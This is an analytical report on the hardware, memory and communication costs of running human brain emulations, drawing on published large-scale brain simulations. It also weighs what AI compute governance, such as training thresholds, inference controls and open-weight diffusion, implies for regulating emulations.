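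The delay between brain areas depends on how long the nerve fibres connecting them are and how fast they conduct. *A differentiable brain simulator bridging brain simulation and brain-inspired computing* (2023) uses a conduction speed of 3.5 metres per second for these connections. At that speed, a spike takes 29 milliseconds to travel 10 centimetres, and light could travel 5,700 kilometres through optical fibre in the same time. However, thicker nerve fibres conduct faster, and the fastest ones determine how far apart the sites can be. If those conducted at 20 metres per second, the delay over 10 centimetres would be 5 milliseconds, and the sites could be at most 1,000 kilometres apart.

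The amount of data is also manageable. If each fibre carries one spike per second and each spike takes 8 bytes, the traffic is:

200 million × 1 × 8 bytes = 1.6 gigabytes per second, or about 13 gigabits per second

Eight bytes are enough for the fibre's number and the time of the spike. The sending site can send these once per spike rather than once per synapse, because the receiving site can store a list of each fibre's synapses and look them up when a spike arrives. Each node of LineShine has eight network interfaces of 200 gigabits per second, and one interface could carry 15 times the callosal traffic.

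Real traffic would be heavier, reaching 38 gigabits per second at three spikes per second, and it would come in bursts. Feng and colleagues found that messages in the CerebroSim runs averaged 357 bytes, but the largest was 53,320 bytes. If a burst exceeded the link's capacity, both sites would have to pause until it cleared.

This example leaves out several other pathways. Smaller bundles of fibres also join the hemispheres, both hemispheres connect to the brainstem, and most fibres between the cortex and the cerebellum cross to the opposite side. The extra volume probably doesn't matter much, since ten times the callosal traffic would still fit on one of LineShine's interfaces, but the extra deadlines might. Neurons on either side of the brainstem's midline can be millimetres apart, with delays much shorter than 5 milliseconds, so the brainstem would have to stay whole at one site. Each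 half of the cerebellum could run at the same site as the hemisphere it mainly serves, but the two halves also exchange signals directly, which might require the sites to be closer together.

### Why finer splits cost more

The hemispheres are unusually easy to separate. CerebroSim assigns about 16 billion neurons to the cortex, while the corpus callosum, which joins the hemispheres, has about 200 million fibres, or only one for every 80 of those neurons. A cut through the cortex itself would sever far more connections.

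Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*, simulated a standard test model of one square millimetre of cortex, with about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses. Connections between the model's groups of neurons are random, so neighbouring neurons are no more likely to connect than distant ones. If somebody split the patch down the middle between two sites, almost every neuron would have targets on both sides and almost every spike would have to cross. The model produced about 247,000 spikes per second, so the link between the sites would carry roughly 16 megabits per second at 8 bytes per spike.

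That is very little for one patch, but a human cortex has as many neurons as 208,000 such patches. Splitting all of them would create 3.3 terabits per second of traffic, 80 times what the callosum would carry at the same firing rate. The shortest delay would fall from several milliseconds to perhaps 0.1 milliseconds, which would reduce the maximum distance between sites to 20 kilometres at human speed. A careful split of a real cortex might do somewhat better, because real neurons connect to their neighbours more often than the model's neurons do.

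Dividing the same brain among more machines also increases traffic, because a copy of each spike has to go to every machine that holds one of the firing neuron's targets. Feng and colleagues divided the CerebroSim network among almost 295,000 processes, and the average process sent spikes to about 19,000 others.

### Does computation or communication dominate?

Members of an internet forum have argued about how far this division could go. The discussion began with the idea that the future might contain a few extremely fast emulations rather than many slower ones. One person thinking a thousand times faster might solve a hard problem more efficiently than a thousand people who each have to learn the background and then coordinate.

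Whether one emulation could be split across sites or run on ordinary machines depends on whether adding machines keeps making it faster. The member who proposed the idea thought it would, because signals in the brain travel at only tens of metres per second. If the brain were divided into small cubes, each cube would need signals only from its six neighbours. On this view, a million machines might run an emulation 500,000 times as fast as one machine.

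Another member replied that communication between machines would be the main limit. Neurons have many synapses, and only a few connections separate any neuron from any other, so each machine might need data from most of the brain at every update. In an example with invented numbers, doubling the speed quadrupled the traffic, and extra machines stopped helping after a threefold speed-up. The member accepted that slow nerve signals would ease the problem considerably, but argued that traffic would still overtake computation as the cubes shrank, because smaller cubes have more surface relative to their volume.

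Experience with simulators supports the second member's view that going faster is difficult. *Exploiting network topology in brain-scale simulations of spiking neural networks* (Lober, Diesmann and Kunkel, 2026) identifies communication as the current bottleneck in large distributed simulations, and Zanichelli and colleagues list memory and the connections between chips as main hardware bottlenecks for mammalian brains. When Schöfmann and colleagues expanded their machine from four chips to eight, the simulation slowed from 22.7 times biological speed to at most 15.6 times.

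The first member's point about slow nerve signals still holds. CerebroSim uses the signal delays to send messages while it calculates, and it passes them from machine to machine much as the cubes would. But its average process has thousands of destinations, so describing each cube as having six neighbours leaves out how much traffic it would have to relay for others.

The two sides disagree less once speed is specified. At human speed, a link between the hemispheres has more capacity than it needs. At 1,000 times human speed, the same link would have to carry 13 terabits per second, and a delay of 0.1 milliseconds in the emulation's time would allow only 20 metres of fibre. An extremely fast emulation would therefore have to be in one room or a few adjoining ones, while slower emulations, which do less thinking per day, would be easier to split up.

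### Running an emulation on ordinary servers

The moderate emulation that cannot form new memories needs 2.7 petabytes, which would fill 34,000 H100s. It would also fit in about 1,350 servers with 2 terabytes of ordinary memory (DRAM) each, and controls that apply only to AI chips would not cover those servers. If each server drew about a kilowatt, together they would draw about 1.4 megawatts, compared with over 40 for the H100s.

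The emulation would run slowly, because ordinary memory is much slower to read. If each synapse receives one spike per second, and each spike requires moving 64 bytes, the emulation moves about 11 petabytes for every second of brain activity. If each server can move at most 900 gigabytes per second, all 1,350 together could move 1.2 petabytes per second, but with the data scattered around the memory they might reach only 10 to 30 percent of that. Each second of brain activity would then take 30 to 90 seconds to emulate. At three spikes per second, it would take three times as long.

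The processors would slow the emulation too. Updating the neurons takes 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations per simulated second. If each server performed 10 trillion operations per second, those operations would take 22 seconds, so even much faster memory would not bring the emulation up to human speed.

Measured speeds on ordinary servers suggest that the estimate is, if anything, optimistic, even though some of its assumptions may be pessimistic. Schöfmann and colleagues, for example, reduce the scattering by storing each sending neuron's synapses next to one another. In the benchmarks they list, NEST took 0.53 seconds on two server nodes to simulate one second of activity in the patch of cortex. Each node therefore handled roughly 900 million synaptic events per second, where one event is the arrival of one spike at one synapse. At that rate, 1,350 servers would run a human brain about 140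 times slower than real time. Newer servers might be faster, and spreading such a small network over two nodes probably wasted some of their capacity.

An older result is much slower. *Scaling of a large-scale simulation of synchronous slow-wave and asynchronous awake-like activity* (2019) reports 2.3 to 4.1 billion synaptic events per second on up to 64 servers with 16 processor cores each. If that speed needed all 64, 1,350 of the same servers would run a human brain 2,000 to 3,500 times slower than real time. A reasonable estimate is therefore that memory would limit modern servers to running an emulation tens to perhaps a hundred times slower than real time, and only well-designed software would reach that speed.

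Adding servers could make the emulation faster, as long as communication between them kept up. Reaching human speed would take 30 to 90 times as many servers, or about 40,000 to 120,000. The same job would take fewer H100s, so ordinary servers make sense only for someone who can accept a slow emulation or cannot get AI chips.

At the other extreme, the emulation could run from flash drives. Ninety drives of 30 terabytes each would hold 2.7 petabytes. If each drive read 7 gigabytes per second, reading every synapse once would take over an hour. At one spike per second, the emulation would have to read them all once for each simulated second, so one simulated day would take about 12 years. The memory requirement therefore sets a minimum number of machines only if the emulation has to run at a useful speed.

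Home computers have slow hardware and slow connections. If each one contributed 16 gigabytes of memory, an emulation would need about 170,000 of them. If signals took 20 milliseconds to travel between two computers simulating neighbouring tissue, but only 0.1 milliseconds between the neurons being simulated, the whole emulation would run at least 200 times slower than real time. Each computer would hold about a billion synapses. Even at that speed, it would have to receive around 320 megabits per second continuously if nearly all their input came from other computers. Keeping neighbouring neurons on the same computer would reduce the traffic, but whenever one computer dropped out, all the others would still have to wait for a replacement.

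### What a slow emulation could still be used for

Running 30 to 90 times slower than real time, an emulation would take one to three months to experience one day, so an employer would get very little work from it. Ten minutes of thought would take 5 to 15 hours, so ordinary conversation would be impossible, although the emulation could answer letters. That might be enough for someone who wanted an expert's opinion on a question that could wait, or to extract a secret from the emulated person's memory.

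A person hoping to survive as an emulation would gain little from running slowly, because the file could stay in storage until better hardware was available and the person would not notice the gap.

If an emulation can suffer, running it more slowly should not make any moment of mistreatment less painful. A year of computing would contain 4 to 12 days of experience, which limits the total suffering but still allows a serious crime. For the single-copy aim, 1,350 ordinary servers are therefore almost as much of a problem as a large cluster of AI chips, and they are easier to overlook.

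For the population aim, slow emulations matter much less. A million of them running at once would need 1.35 billion servers, and together they would do only as much thinking as 11,000 to 33,000 people. But some ways of abusing numbers need very little thinking, and a limit on hardware restricts only how many emulations run at the same time. If copies could vote, and each needed just one hour of experience to do so, a single installation could run about 400 to 1,200 of them one after another during a four-year term.

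## What large brain simulations have measured

Neuroscientists have already run networks with as many neurons as a human brain, so some of the calculated figures can be checked against measurements from real machines. None of these networks is an emulation, because nobody has a wiring diagram of a human brain. Their programmers filled in most of the connections at random. The runs are therefore useful tests of memory use and speed, but not of whether a simulated person would work.

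### Networks as large as a human brain

In *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, Lu, Du and colleagues (2022) simulated 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 GPUs. They used the leaky integrate-and-fire model, in which each neuron has a single voltage. Incoming spikes raise or lower the voltage, and it decays between spikes. When it crosses a threshold, the neuron fires and the voltage resets. Simulating one second of brain activity took 65 seconds when the neurons fired about 7 times a second, 79 seconds at 15 times a second and 119 seconds at 30.

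A lower firing rate would not have sped up the simulation much. From the lowest firing rate to the highest, the number of spikes more than quadrupled but the computing time less than doubled. Extending a straight line through those two points to zero spikes leaves about 49 seconds of computing time, so at a firing rate of one spike per second the machine would probably still have run about 50 times slower than real time. Each GPU had only about 6 million simple neurons to update, which should take a few seconds at most. The GPUs presumably spent most of the 49 seconds exchanging messages and waiting for each other.

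An emulation would be harder to run than this network. Lu and colleagues gave cortical neurons about 1,000 inputs each, but acknowledge that real ones can have 10,000. They also left out transmission delays and learning, and tested the model's precision with time steps of a millisecond, ten times the usual length. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues point out in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (2025) that the program does not store information about individual synapses. This probably explains how the network fitted on GPUs with 16 gigabytes of memory each, which works out to less than 5 bytes per synapse across the network.

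The largest run published so far appears to be CerebroSim, which simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes of LineShine, a supercomputer with no GPUs. Each node has two processors with 304 ARM cores each, 64 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory and 512 gigabytes of ordinary memory. Feng and colleagues needed at least 4,608 nodes to fit the network. Those nodes have 2.65 petabytes of memory, nearly 90 percent of it ordinary. The calculation for an emulation on ordinary servers gave almost the same amount, 2.7 petabytes.

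The match is partly a coincidence, since CerebroSim has fewer synapses than the 170 trillion assumed in that calculation. The program can regenerate synapses from a formula instead of storing them, which reduced memory use to 22 percent of the baseline in a test on a small part of the brain. An emulation of a particular person could not use this method. But the run shows that a network of this size can be simulated without AI chips.

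Feng and colleagues report a speed of 24.44 petaflop/s (24.44 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second), which is about 1 percent of the nodes' theoretical peak. They do not say how long one simulated second took to run.

A human-scale run on JUPITER, a European supercomputer in Germany, is still a plan. Golosio and colleagues, who include the neurophysicist Markus Diesmann, ran 230 million neurons and 2.6 trillion synapses on 1,024 A100 GPUs of another supercomputer, Leonardo. They extrapolated from that run to conclude that a network on JUPITER could match the human cortex, with 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. Futurism reported this extrapolation as a demonstration by a team led by Diesmann.

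The extrapolation is plausible. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026) lists 23,536 chips for JUPITER, each with 96 gigabytes of fast memory, or 2.3 petabytes in total. At the density of the Leonardo run, 100 trillion connections would need slightly more, 2.5 petabytes, but some of the data could go into JUPITER's ordinary memory. No result from a full-size run seems to have appeared yet.

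### The cost of detailed neurons

In November 2025 the University of Electro-Communications (2025) in Japan announced a far more detailed simulation of a much smaller brain region, the whole mouse cortex. The simulation has 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses and ran on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. Each neuron is modeled as a tree of many compartments, and according to the Allen Institute, an American partner in the project, the model captures ion flows and voltages within them. Feng and colleagues report that the run used 145,728 nodes, or about 62 neurons per node. A blog post, *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025), gives the speed as about 32 seconds of computing per simulated second.

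Golosio and colleagues ran a network with nearly as many synapses as the Fugaku run on 32 GPUs. Their model covers one square millimetre of each of 32 vision-related areas of the macaque cortex, with 4.1 million simple neurons and 24.2 billion synapses. It ran 15 times slower than real time on V100 GPUs from 2017, and it fits on eight of the newer A100s. The detail inside its neurons, rather than the number of connections, therefore explains why the Fugaku run needed thousands of times more machines.

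Feng and colleagues cite an estimated 7.31 petaflop/s for the Fugaku run. Each simulated second took 32 seconds to compute, or about 26 billion operations per neuron. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*'s moderate case uses about 160 million, even though it updates every synapse at every step. At the Fugaku rate, simulating a human brain in real time would require 2.2 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s, or 33 million H100s running at full speed.

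This estimate is rough, since it combines an estimated rate with a speed reported second-hand. But it falls between the moderate case and the middle level from the 2008 workshop. If an emulation needs neurons this detailed, one copy would need most of the world's AI chips, and skipping idle synapses would save very little.

### Neuromorphic chips and the fruit fly

Neuromorphic hardware implements spiking neurons in its circuits. A chip has many small cores, and each core stores its own neurons and synapses beside the circuits that update them. The cores send each other spikes as short messages. This design suits event-driven simulation.

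In *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025) simulated the brain of an adult fruit fly on 12 of Intel's Loihi 2 chips. They used the fly's wiring diagram, which has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, and merged synapses that join the same two neurons. In their main test, they stimulated about 20 neurons that respond to sugar, and activity spread to a few hundred others. The chips simulated one second of brain activity in 54 milliseconds, about 19 times faster than real time. Brian 2, a conventional simulator, took 4.4 seconds.

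Loihi 2's speed advantage over Brian 2 shrinks as the simulated brain becomes more active. When every neuron fired 40 times a second, Loihi 2 took 5.8 seconds and was only 2.4 times faster than Brian 2. Neurons in the human cortex mostly fire at low rates, which suits this hardware.

Intel's Hala Point combines 1,152 Loihi 2 chips. Holding a human brain's synapses would probably take far more than the estimated 1,300 or so of these machines. Wang and colleagues describe 120 available cores per chip and 128 kilobytes of synaptic memory per core. That gives Hala Point about 18 gigabytes in total, or roughly one bit for each of the 128 billion synapses it is supposed to hold, and a synapse in an emulation would need many times more.

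At the density of the fly network, a human brain would fill about 35,000 Hala Points. Better software might reduce that number. The fly network used only 56 percent of the synaptic memory in its cores, because the space for the programs that route spikes filled up first.

Wang and colleagues saved memory by letting inputs with the same strength share one entry, which reduced the largest number of inputs stored for any neuron from 10,356 to 165. This works only if the strengths never change, so most of the saving would disappear if each synapse learned separately.

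Realistic wiring has also been hard to simulate on other neuromorphic systems. Schöfmann and colleagues calculate that the analogue BrainScaleS-2 would need over 2,000 chips to run the standard model of one square millimetre of cortex. SpiNNaker originally ran that model 20 times slower than real time, and reached real time only after its programmers redistributed the work specifically for that model.

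### What slows the simulations down

Processors simulating networks of simple neurons spend most of their time waiting for data. Schöfmann and colleagues explain that each spike triggers only a little arithmetic but requires reading many scattered memory locations. Golosio and colleagues identify spike communication between nodes as the main bottleneck in large distributed simulations, with or without GPUs. Lu and colleagues mention both problems. In CerebroSim, moving the synapses and their index into high-bandwidth memory sped up spike delivery, and a better messaging method improved the whole program's performance by 59 to 262 percent.

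Links between supercomputer nodes work best with packets of 4 to 8 kilobytes, but the average CerebroSim message is 357 bytes. Feng and colleagues calculate that sending these messages separately would use only about 4.4 percent of a link's bandwidth, so their program bundles them. A supercomputer with faster processors but the same memory and network would run these brain simulations at nearly the same speed.

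The Fugaku run is one exception, because its detailed neurons need so much arithmetic that moving data matters less. At 16 bytes per synapse, each node would have held less than 3 megabytes of synapse data.

Graphcore's AI chips avoid slow memory by keeping everything in small, very fast memories beside the cores. Schöfmann and colleagues ran the cortical model very fast on four of these chips but could not fit it on fewer. At 75 million synapses per chip, a human brain would need 2.3 million chips.

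The same researchers compare the energy used each time a spike reaches a synapse. If a human brain's synapses each received one spike per second, the figures imply the following power at human speed:

- Two ordinary server nodes: 0.48 microjoules, or 82 megawatts for a whole brain.
- One RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card: 0.074 microjoules, or 13 megawatts.
- Four Graphcore chips: 0.013 microjoules, or 2.2 megawatts.

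The original studies measured different parts of their systems, and none included the power needed to connect thousands of machines, so the true figures would be higher. An emulation running at human speed would draw megawatts on any of this hardware.

### Measured and calculated needs

| Network | Synapses | Hardware | Synapses per chip or node | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human scale, simple neurons (Lu and colleagues) | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 GPUs | 3.4 billion | 65–119 times slower than real time |
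| Human scale, simple neurons (Feng and colleagues) | 100 trillion | 18,432 nodes; 4,608 at minimum | 22 billion at minimum | Not published |
| Macaque visual areas, simple neurons (Golosio and colleagues) | 24.2 billion | 32 V100s | 760 million | 15 times slower |
| Mouse cortex, detailed neurons (Fugaku) | 26 billion | 145,728 nodes | 180,000 | About 32 times slower |
| Fruit fly, simple neurons (Wang and colleagues) | 50 million | 12 Loihi 2 chips | 4.2 million | 19 times faster, with little activity |
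| One square millimetre of cortex, simple neurons (Schöfmann and colleagues) | 300 million | 4 Graphcore chips | 75 million | 22.7 times faster |

The measurements support the calculated memory needs. Golosio and colleagues fitted 2.5 billion synapses on each 64-gigabyte A100 in their largest run, and 3 billion on each when they fitted the macaque model onto eight. At those densities, 170 trillion synapses would need the memory of 45,000 to 54,000 H100s. The calculated figure was 34,000 for an emulation that cannot form new memories. The difference is unsurprising, because the calculation leaves out the tables each GPU uses to route its spikes.

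A result for a single chip agrees with the calculated speeds. Schöfmann and colleagues list a result for the RTX 4090, which simulated one second of the cortical model in 0.27 seconds and so handled about 3.6 billion synaptic events per second. At the LessWrong post on emulation costs' figure of 64 bytes per event, this would use about 23 percent of the card's memory bandwidth of 1 terabyte per second, which is within the 10 to 30 percent the post assumed.

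The calculated speeds look too optimistic for thousands of chips working together. Each GPU in the run by Lu and colleagues handled a tenth as many events per second as the RTX 4090 at the lowest firing rate, and a quarter as many at the highest. The GPUs were older, but communication between them probably accounts for much of the gap. The LessWrong post calculates that 20,000 H100s could run an emulation at up to five times human speed, but every published human-scale run has been more than 50 times slower than real time.

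The same caution applies to the estimated speed of an emulation on ordinary servers, which relies on measurements from only a few machines. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) reports a much slower run on a large number of ordinary processors in Japan's K computer. Using 82,944 nodes, the K computer took 2,482 seconds to simulate one second of a network with 1.86 billion neurons and 11.1 trillion synapses. Programs and computer networks have improved a lot since that run, but a hidden emulation on ordinary servers could easily be several times slower than the estimate.

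### How far the runs are from an emulation

Lu and colleagues came closest to modelling a particular person. They scanned one author's brain with MRI and used the scans to set the number of neurons in each of about 24,000 blocks and the probability of connections between blocks. A block contains 3.6 million neurons on average, and the scans don't show how any two of them connect. The model's activity at rest correlated at 0.93 with the author's scans, but this is a weak test because the program kept adjusting the model to follow those same scans.

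In a better test, which used a visual task, the researchers fitted only the region that receives visual input and let activity spread through the rest of the model. The average correlation fell to 0.53. The model's activity also helped predict how pleasant the author found various pictures, with a correlation of 0.58. These results are impressive for such a crude model, but a match with blood-flow signals averaged over millions of neurons is very weak evidence about whether the model has anyone's memories.

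The fly models use real wiring, but their neurons are all of one simple kind and their synapses never change. Feng and colleagues also left out long-term plasticity, because biologists don't know enough about it to set its parameters across a whole brain. Adding it would require more memory and computing, and synapses could no longer be regenerated from a formula or share strengths. The measured hardware needs are therefore more likely to be too low than too high for an emulation that can learn.

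Better software could have the opposite effect, since academics wrote these programs for research, with far less engineering effort than AI companies put into theirs. The CerebroSim improvements suggest that twofold or threefold gains are still available, but larger ones are less certain. According to Schöfmann and colleagues, the gains from a long competition to speed up the standard cortical model have mostly followed improvements in hardware.

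### Brains that already fit on uncontrollable hardware

Some animal brains are so small that hardware controls could not prevent their emulation. The table below assumes 16 bytes per synapse, simple neurons, no learning, and servers with 2 terabytes of ordinary memory each. The rat-scale network comes from *Digital Twin Brain*.

| Brain or network | Synapses | Memory | Ordinary hardware that could hold it |
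|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | 50 million | 0.8 GB | A laptop |
| Mouse cortex | 26 billion | 420 GB | One server |
| Rat-scale network, 58 million neurons | 460 billion | 7.4 TB | Four servers |
| K computer network, 1.86 billion neurons | 11.1 trillion | 180 TB | 90 servers |
| Human | 170 trillion | 2.7 PB | 1,350 servers |

Gaming hardware can run the smallest of these simulations, so controls on data-centre chips alone would not stop anyone from simulating a fly's nervous system. Zanichelli and colleagues note that a single GPU can simulate an entire insect-scale nervous system. *Constructive community race* (2025), a history of the competition over the cortical model, describes a 2021 comparison in which a gaming card, the RTX 2080 Ti, ran the model faster than the V100, a data-centre chip.

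If one server matched the speed measured on the cortical model, it would run a mouse cortex whose neurons each fire once per second about 30 times slower than real time. With neurons as detailed as those in the Fugaku run, the same cortex would need a supercomputer. Whether a regulator could find a hidden mouse emulation therefore depends on how much detail the emulation needs, which nobody knows. Nobody has a complete wiring diagram of a mouse brain, but researchers have them for the fruit fly and the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. Anyone with a laptop could run a simple model of either.

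## What the running of AI models shows about governing small-scale computing

Like emulations, AI models are expensive to create but cheap to copy, and running them takes far fewer resources than creating them. Governments have been trying to regulate AI models for several years. The results so far are discouraging for controlling every copy, but some of them depend on a feature of AI models that emulations lack.

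### Rules that apply only to training

The best-known legal thresholds for AI are based on training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and gives its developer extra duties. The revoked American order set its reporting threshold at 10<sup>26</sup>. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, training compute is a useful proxy for what a model can do. The measure also suited an industry in which a few laboratories ran a few very long computations.

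*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that neither threshold creates any duty for running a model. Under both, a company that runs a million copies is in the same position as one that runs a single copy.

A similar threshold might catch the work behind the first human emulation, but it would not limit the number of copies.

Even for AI, training compute has become a worse guide to capability. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot published in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train, below the European threshold. It scores 148 on an index that combines many tests of ability. GPT-4, from March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, above the threshold, but scores lower, at 126.

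### Ord's argument about inference

A developer can also improve a model's answers after training by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts at the same problem. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that this could stop regulation by training compute from working. His rule of thumb is that multiplying inference by ten improves a model about as much as multiplying its training compute by five. Multiplying inference by 10,000 would then match multiplying training compute by about 630. A model that took 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train, well below both thresholds, could perform like one that took nearly 10<sup>27</sup>.

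The main limitation, which Ord acknowledges, is that many of these techniques stop helping beyond some point, and getting past it takes substantial research. The gains also vary by problem and are largest where answers are easy to check, as in some kinds of mathematics and programming. But developers were raising this limit quickly when he wrote. OpenAI had demonstrated its o3 model using 10,000 times as much computing as its smallest reasoning model.

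A regulator could try adding inference to the total, but Ord thinks this would be a different and harder kind of rule. Existing thresholds identify dangerous objects, but one that included inference would identify dangerous uses, so the same file could be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another. A limit on the population of emulations has the same problem, because nobody can tell from the file how many copies are running or how fast.

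Ord also argues, more optimistically, that stealing a model's weights is less useful if the model is expensive to run, because the thief still has to pay for the computing. This applies even more strongly to emulations, since someone who stole a human emulation would need about 34,000 H100s to hold it in fast memory, or 1,350 ordinary servers to run it slowly.

However, part of Ord's argument is that a stolen model loses value as training gets cheaper, since the thief could train an equivalent model instead. Nobody can make an equivalent of a particular person without scanning that person's brain. A thief could keep a stolen emulation for twenty years until the hardware to run it was affordable, and its memories might still be valuable.

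### Controls on running a model

Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, reviewed twenty ways to govern AI models while they run. Six monitor what a model is doing, seven verify that the monitoring is accurate, and seven enforce limits. For fifteen of them, at least one major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially. These fifteen include metering each request, identifying customers, limiting how fast they can send requests, and suspending their accounts. The other five include proving cryptographically that a particular model produced a particular answer and measuring the energy each request uses.

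The ratings are mostly one person's judgment. A second rater checked seven of the twenty, agreed on five and differed by one point on the other two. A rating of "currently deployable" means only that the technology exists. Ansari separately assesses how well each mechanism would work against different opponents.

| Opponent | Mechanisms rated adequate, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| A user with few resources | 13 |
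| A user with a state's resources | 3 |
| A deployer with a state's resources | 0 |

A deployer is whoever operates the computers that run the model. Against a deployer with a state's resources, Ansari rates seventeen mechanisms inadequate and three partial, mainly because such a deployer can use its own machines and avoid the commercial platforms where the controls operate. Ansari rates limits on the rate of requests as partial because a deployer still needs a commercial platform to reach commercial scale. Those limits would not help against someone running a hidden emulation, who may have no customers.

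Ansari's ratings cover large commercial providers, not models on private machines. If somebody runs a published model on a laptop, no provider can meter its use, check the user's identity or close the account. Ansari says regulators would then have to control the hardware instead. For emulations, then, controls on running them can't make up for hardware controls that fail.

The deployable mechanisms could still help with emulations that run on rented computers. About seven of the fifteen should work with little change, because they control a customer's access whatever the software is. They cover metering, customer identity, the region where the work runs, licensing, geographic restrictions, rate limits and suspension. Suspension might be fairly harmless if the provider saved the emulation's state first. Most of the other eight inspect or restrict things that language models do, such as citing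 documents or calling other programs.

Monitoring emulations would also raise a more serious privacy problem than monitoring AI models. Ansari compares checking people's individual AI requests to communications surveillance. A provider that inspected a running emulation in similar detail could be reading somebody's thoughts.

### How quickly AI reaches ordinary hardware

Hardware requirements have not kept powerful AI out of private hands for long. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that a single gaming card costing less than $2,500, Nvidia's RTX 5090, could run models as good as the best from 6 to 12 months earlier. The real delay may be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests.

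Open-weight models of any size, whose weights anyone can download, are closer to the best closed models. The average lag was three months when Epoch AI measured it in October 2025 and four months for January to May 2026, so the gap is not steadily closing. The lag is longer for some abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, gives 6 to 7 months for cyber capabilities in October 2026 and about 7 months for a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

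The largest open-weight models don't fit on a gaming card, so publishing their weights does not immediately let people run them at home. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), Ahmad Osman predicted that by late 2027 a single RTX 5090 would run a smaller, future model that matches GLM 5.2, a large open-weight model.

Most of the progress in running capable AI on gaming cards so far has come from smaller models. GPT-4 has an estimated 1.8 trillion parameters, or weights, according to Epoch AI's August 2025 data. At one byte each, they would fill the memory of 23 H100s. Gemma 3, which Google released in March 2025, has 27 billion parameters and fits on one RTX 5090 at the same precision. It scored 43 percent on a test of difficult science questions, compared with 31 percent for the June 2023 version of GPT-4. The memory needed for this level of performance therefore fell by a factor of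 about 67 in 21 months. The memory on Nvidia's best gaming card grew by only a third from the RTX 4090 in 2022 to the RTX 5090 in 2025.

An emulation can't shrink the way AI models have. Gemma 3 only had to answer questions well, so Google could make it without preserving anything about GPT-4. An emulation has to preserve a particular person's synapses, which at 16 bytes each would fill the memory of about 85,000 RTX 5090s. Only distillation would avoid this requirement, if it works on whole brains.

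The price of a given level of performance on AI tests has also fallen, by a factor of 5 to 10 per year according to *The Price of Progress* (2025). The paper attributes this to economic forces and to more efficient hardware and algorithms. Cheaper and better hardware would help emulations too, as would better simulation software. But an important part of the algorithmic progress in AI is getting the same performance from a smaller model, and an emulation can't be made smaller in this way without discarding information about the brain.

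### One thousand users and one thousand emulations

AI models are also cheap to run because users share them. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, give an approximate formula for the computing needed to process one token, which is a word or part of a word:

operations per token ≈ 2*N* + 2 × layers × attention width × context length

*N*, the number of parameters, is the same for every user. Only the context length, the amount of text the model has to take into account, varies between users. The server similarly stores one shared set of weights, which do not change as the model runs, and a temporary record of each user's conversation. It can also read a weight from memory once and use it for many users' requests.

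Suppose a model has a trillion parameters of one byte each, and each user's conversation takes 10 gigabytes, a generous estimate. Serving one user takes 1.01 terabytes of memory, or 13 H100s. Serving a thousand takes 11 terabytes, or about 140 H100s. That is only about 11 times as much hardware for 1,000 times as many users, though the provider might need more chips to answer everyone quickly.

A thousand emulations of different people would share almost nothing, because each has its own wiring and its synapses change as it runs. At 2.7 petabytes each, they would need 2.7 exabytes of memory, or 34 million H100s. That is most of the 40 million H100-equivalents forecast to exist worldwide at the end of 2026.

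Ord cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that the chips used to train a leading model can afterwards run millions of copies of it. By contrast, the 100,000 H100s in the Colossus data centre could hold only two complete brain emulations.

### What copies of the same person could share

If the thousand emulations were all copies of one scan, they would start with identical wiring, so a computer could store that wiring once and keep only each copy's differences from it.

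The saving could be very large for emulations that can't form new memories. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*'s moderate case models a synapse's short-term state as depending on fixed parameters and the sending neuron's recent spike times. The computer could therefore recalculate that state from a short list of each neuron's latest spikes. With ten spike times per neuron, the lists would take about 3 terabytes per copy, and the neurons' own variables would take another 7. A thousand copies would then need 10 petabytes for their separate states and 2.7 petabytes for the data they share.

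Learning makes sharing harder, because it changes synapses permanently and differently in each copy. If learning has changed 1 percent of a copy's synapses, and each change takes 16 bytes to record, that copy needs an extra 27 terabytes. At 10 percent, it would need an extra 270 terabytes. Nobody knows how quickly copies would diverge, or how many small changes a program could ignore without making the emulated person forget things.

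| What is running | Memory for 1,000 | H100s needed to hold it |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 users of one AI model | 11 TB | 140 |
| 1,000 copies of one person, unable to learn | 13 PB | 160,000 |
| 1,000 copies of one person, each with 1 percent of synapses changed | 40 PB | 500,000 |
| 1,000 emulations of different people, unable to learn | 2.7 EB | 34 million |

Sharing would save much less if the copies had to run at human speed. According to the LessWrong post on emulation costs, reading synapses from memory takes 12,000 to 36,000 H100s per emulation if neurons fire once per second, and sharing the storage does not remove the need for these reads. An AI server can read a weight once for many users because they all need the same weights at the same time. Copies of a person would be thinking about different things, so their neurons would fire at different times. With 1,000 copies and 10,000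 time steps per second, a given neuron would fire in only about one copy every ten steps, so the computer would usually have to read its synapses separately each time it fired.

Running all 1,000 copies at human speed would therefore still take about 12 to 36 million H100s. On 160,000 H100s, they would run roughly 75 to 220 times slower. Software could collect spikes for a few milliseconds and use one reading for several copies, if the delays between neurons allowed it. This would work better with 100,000 copies than with 1,000, which would give large operators an advantage over small ones.

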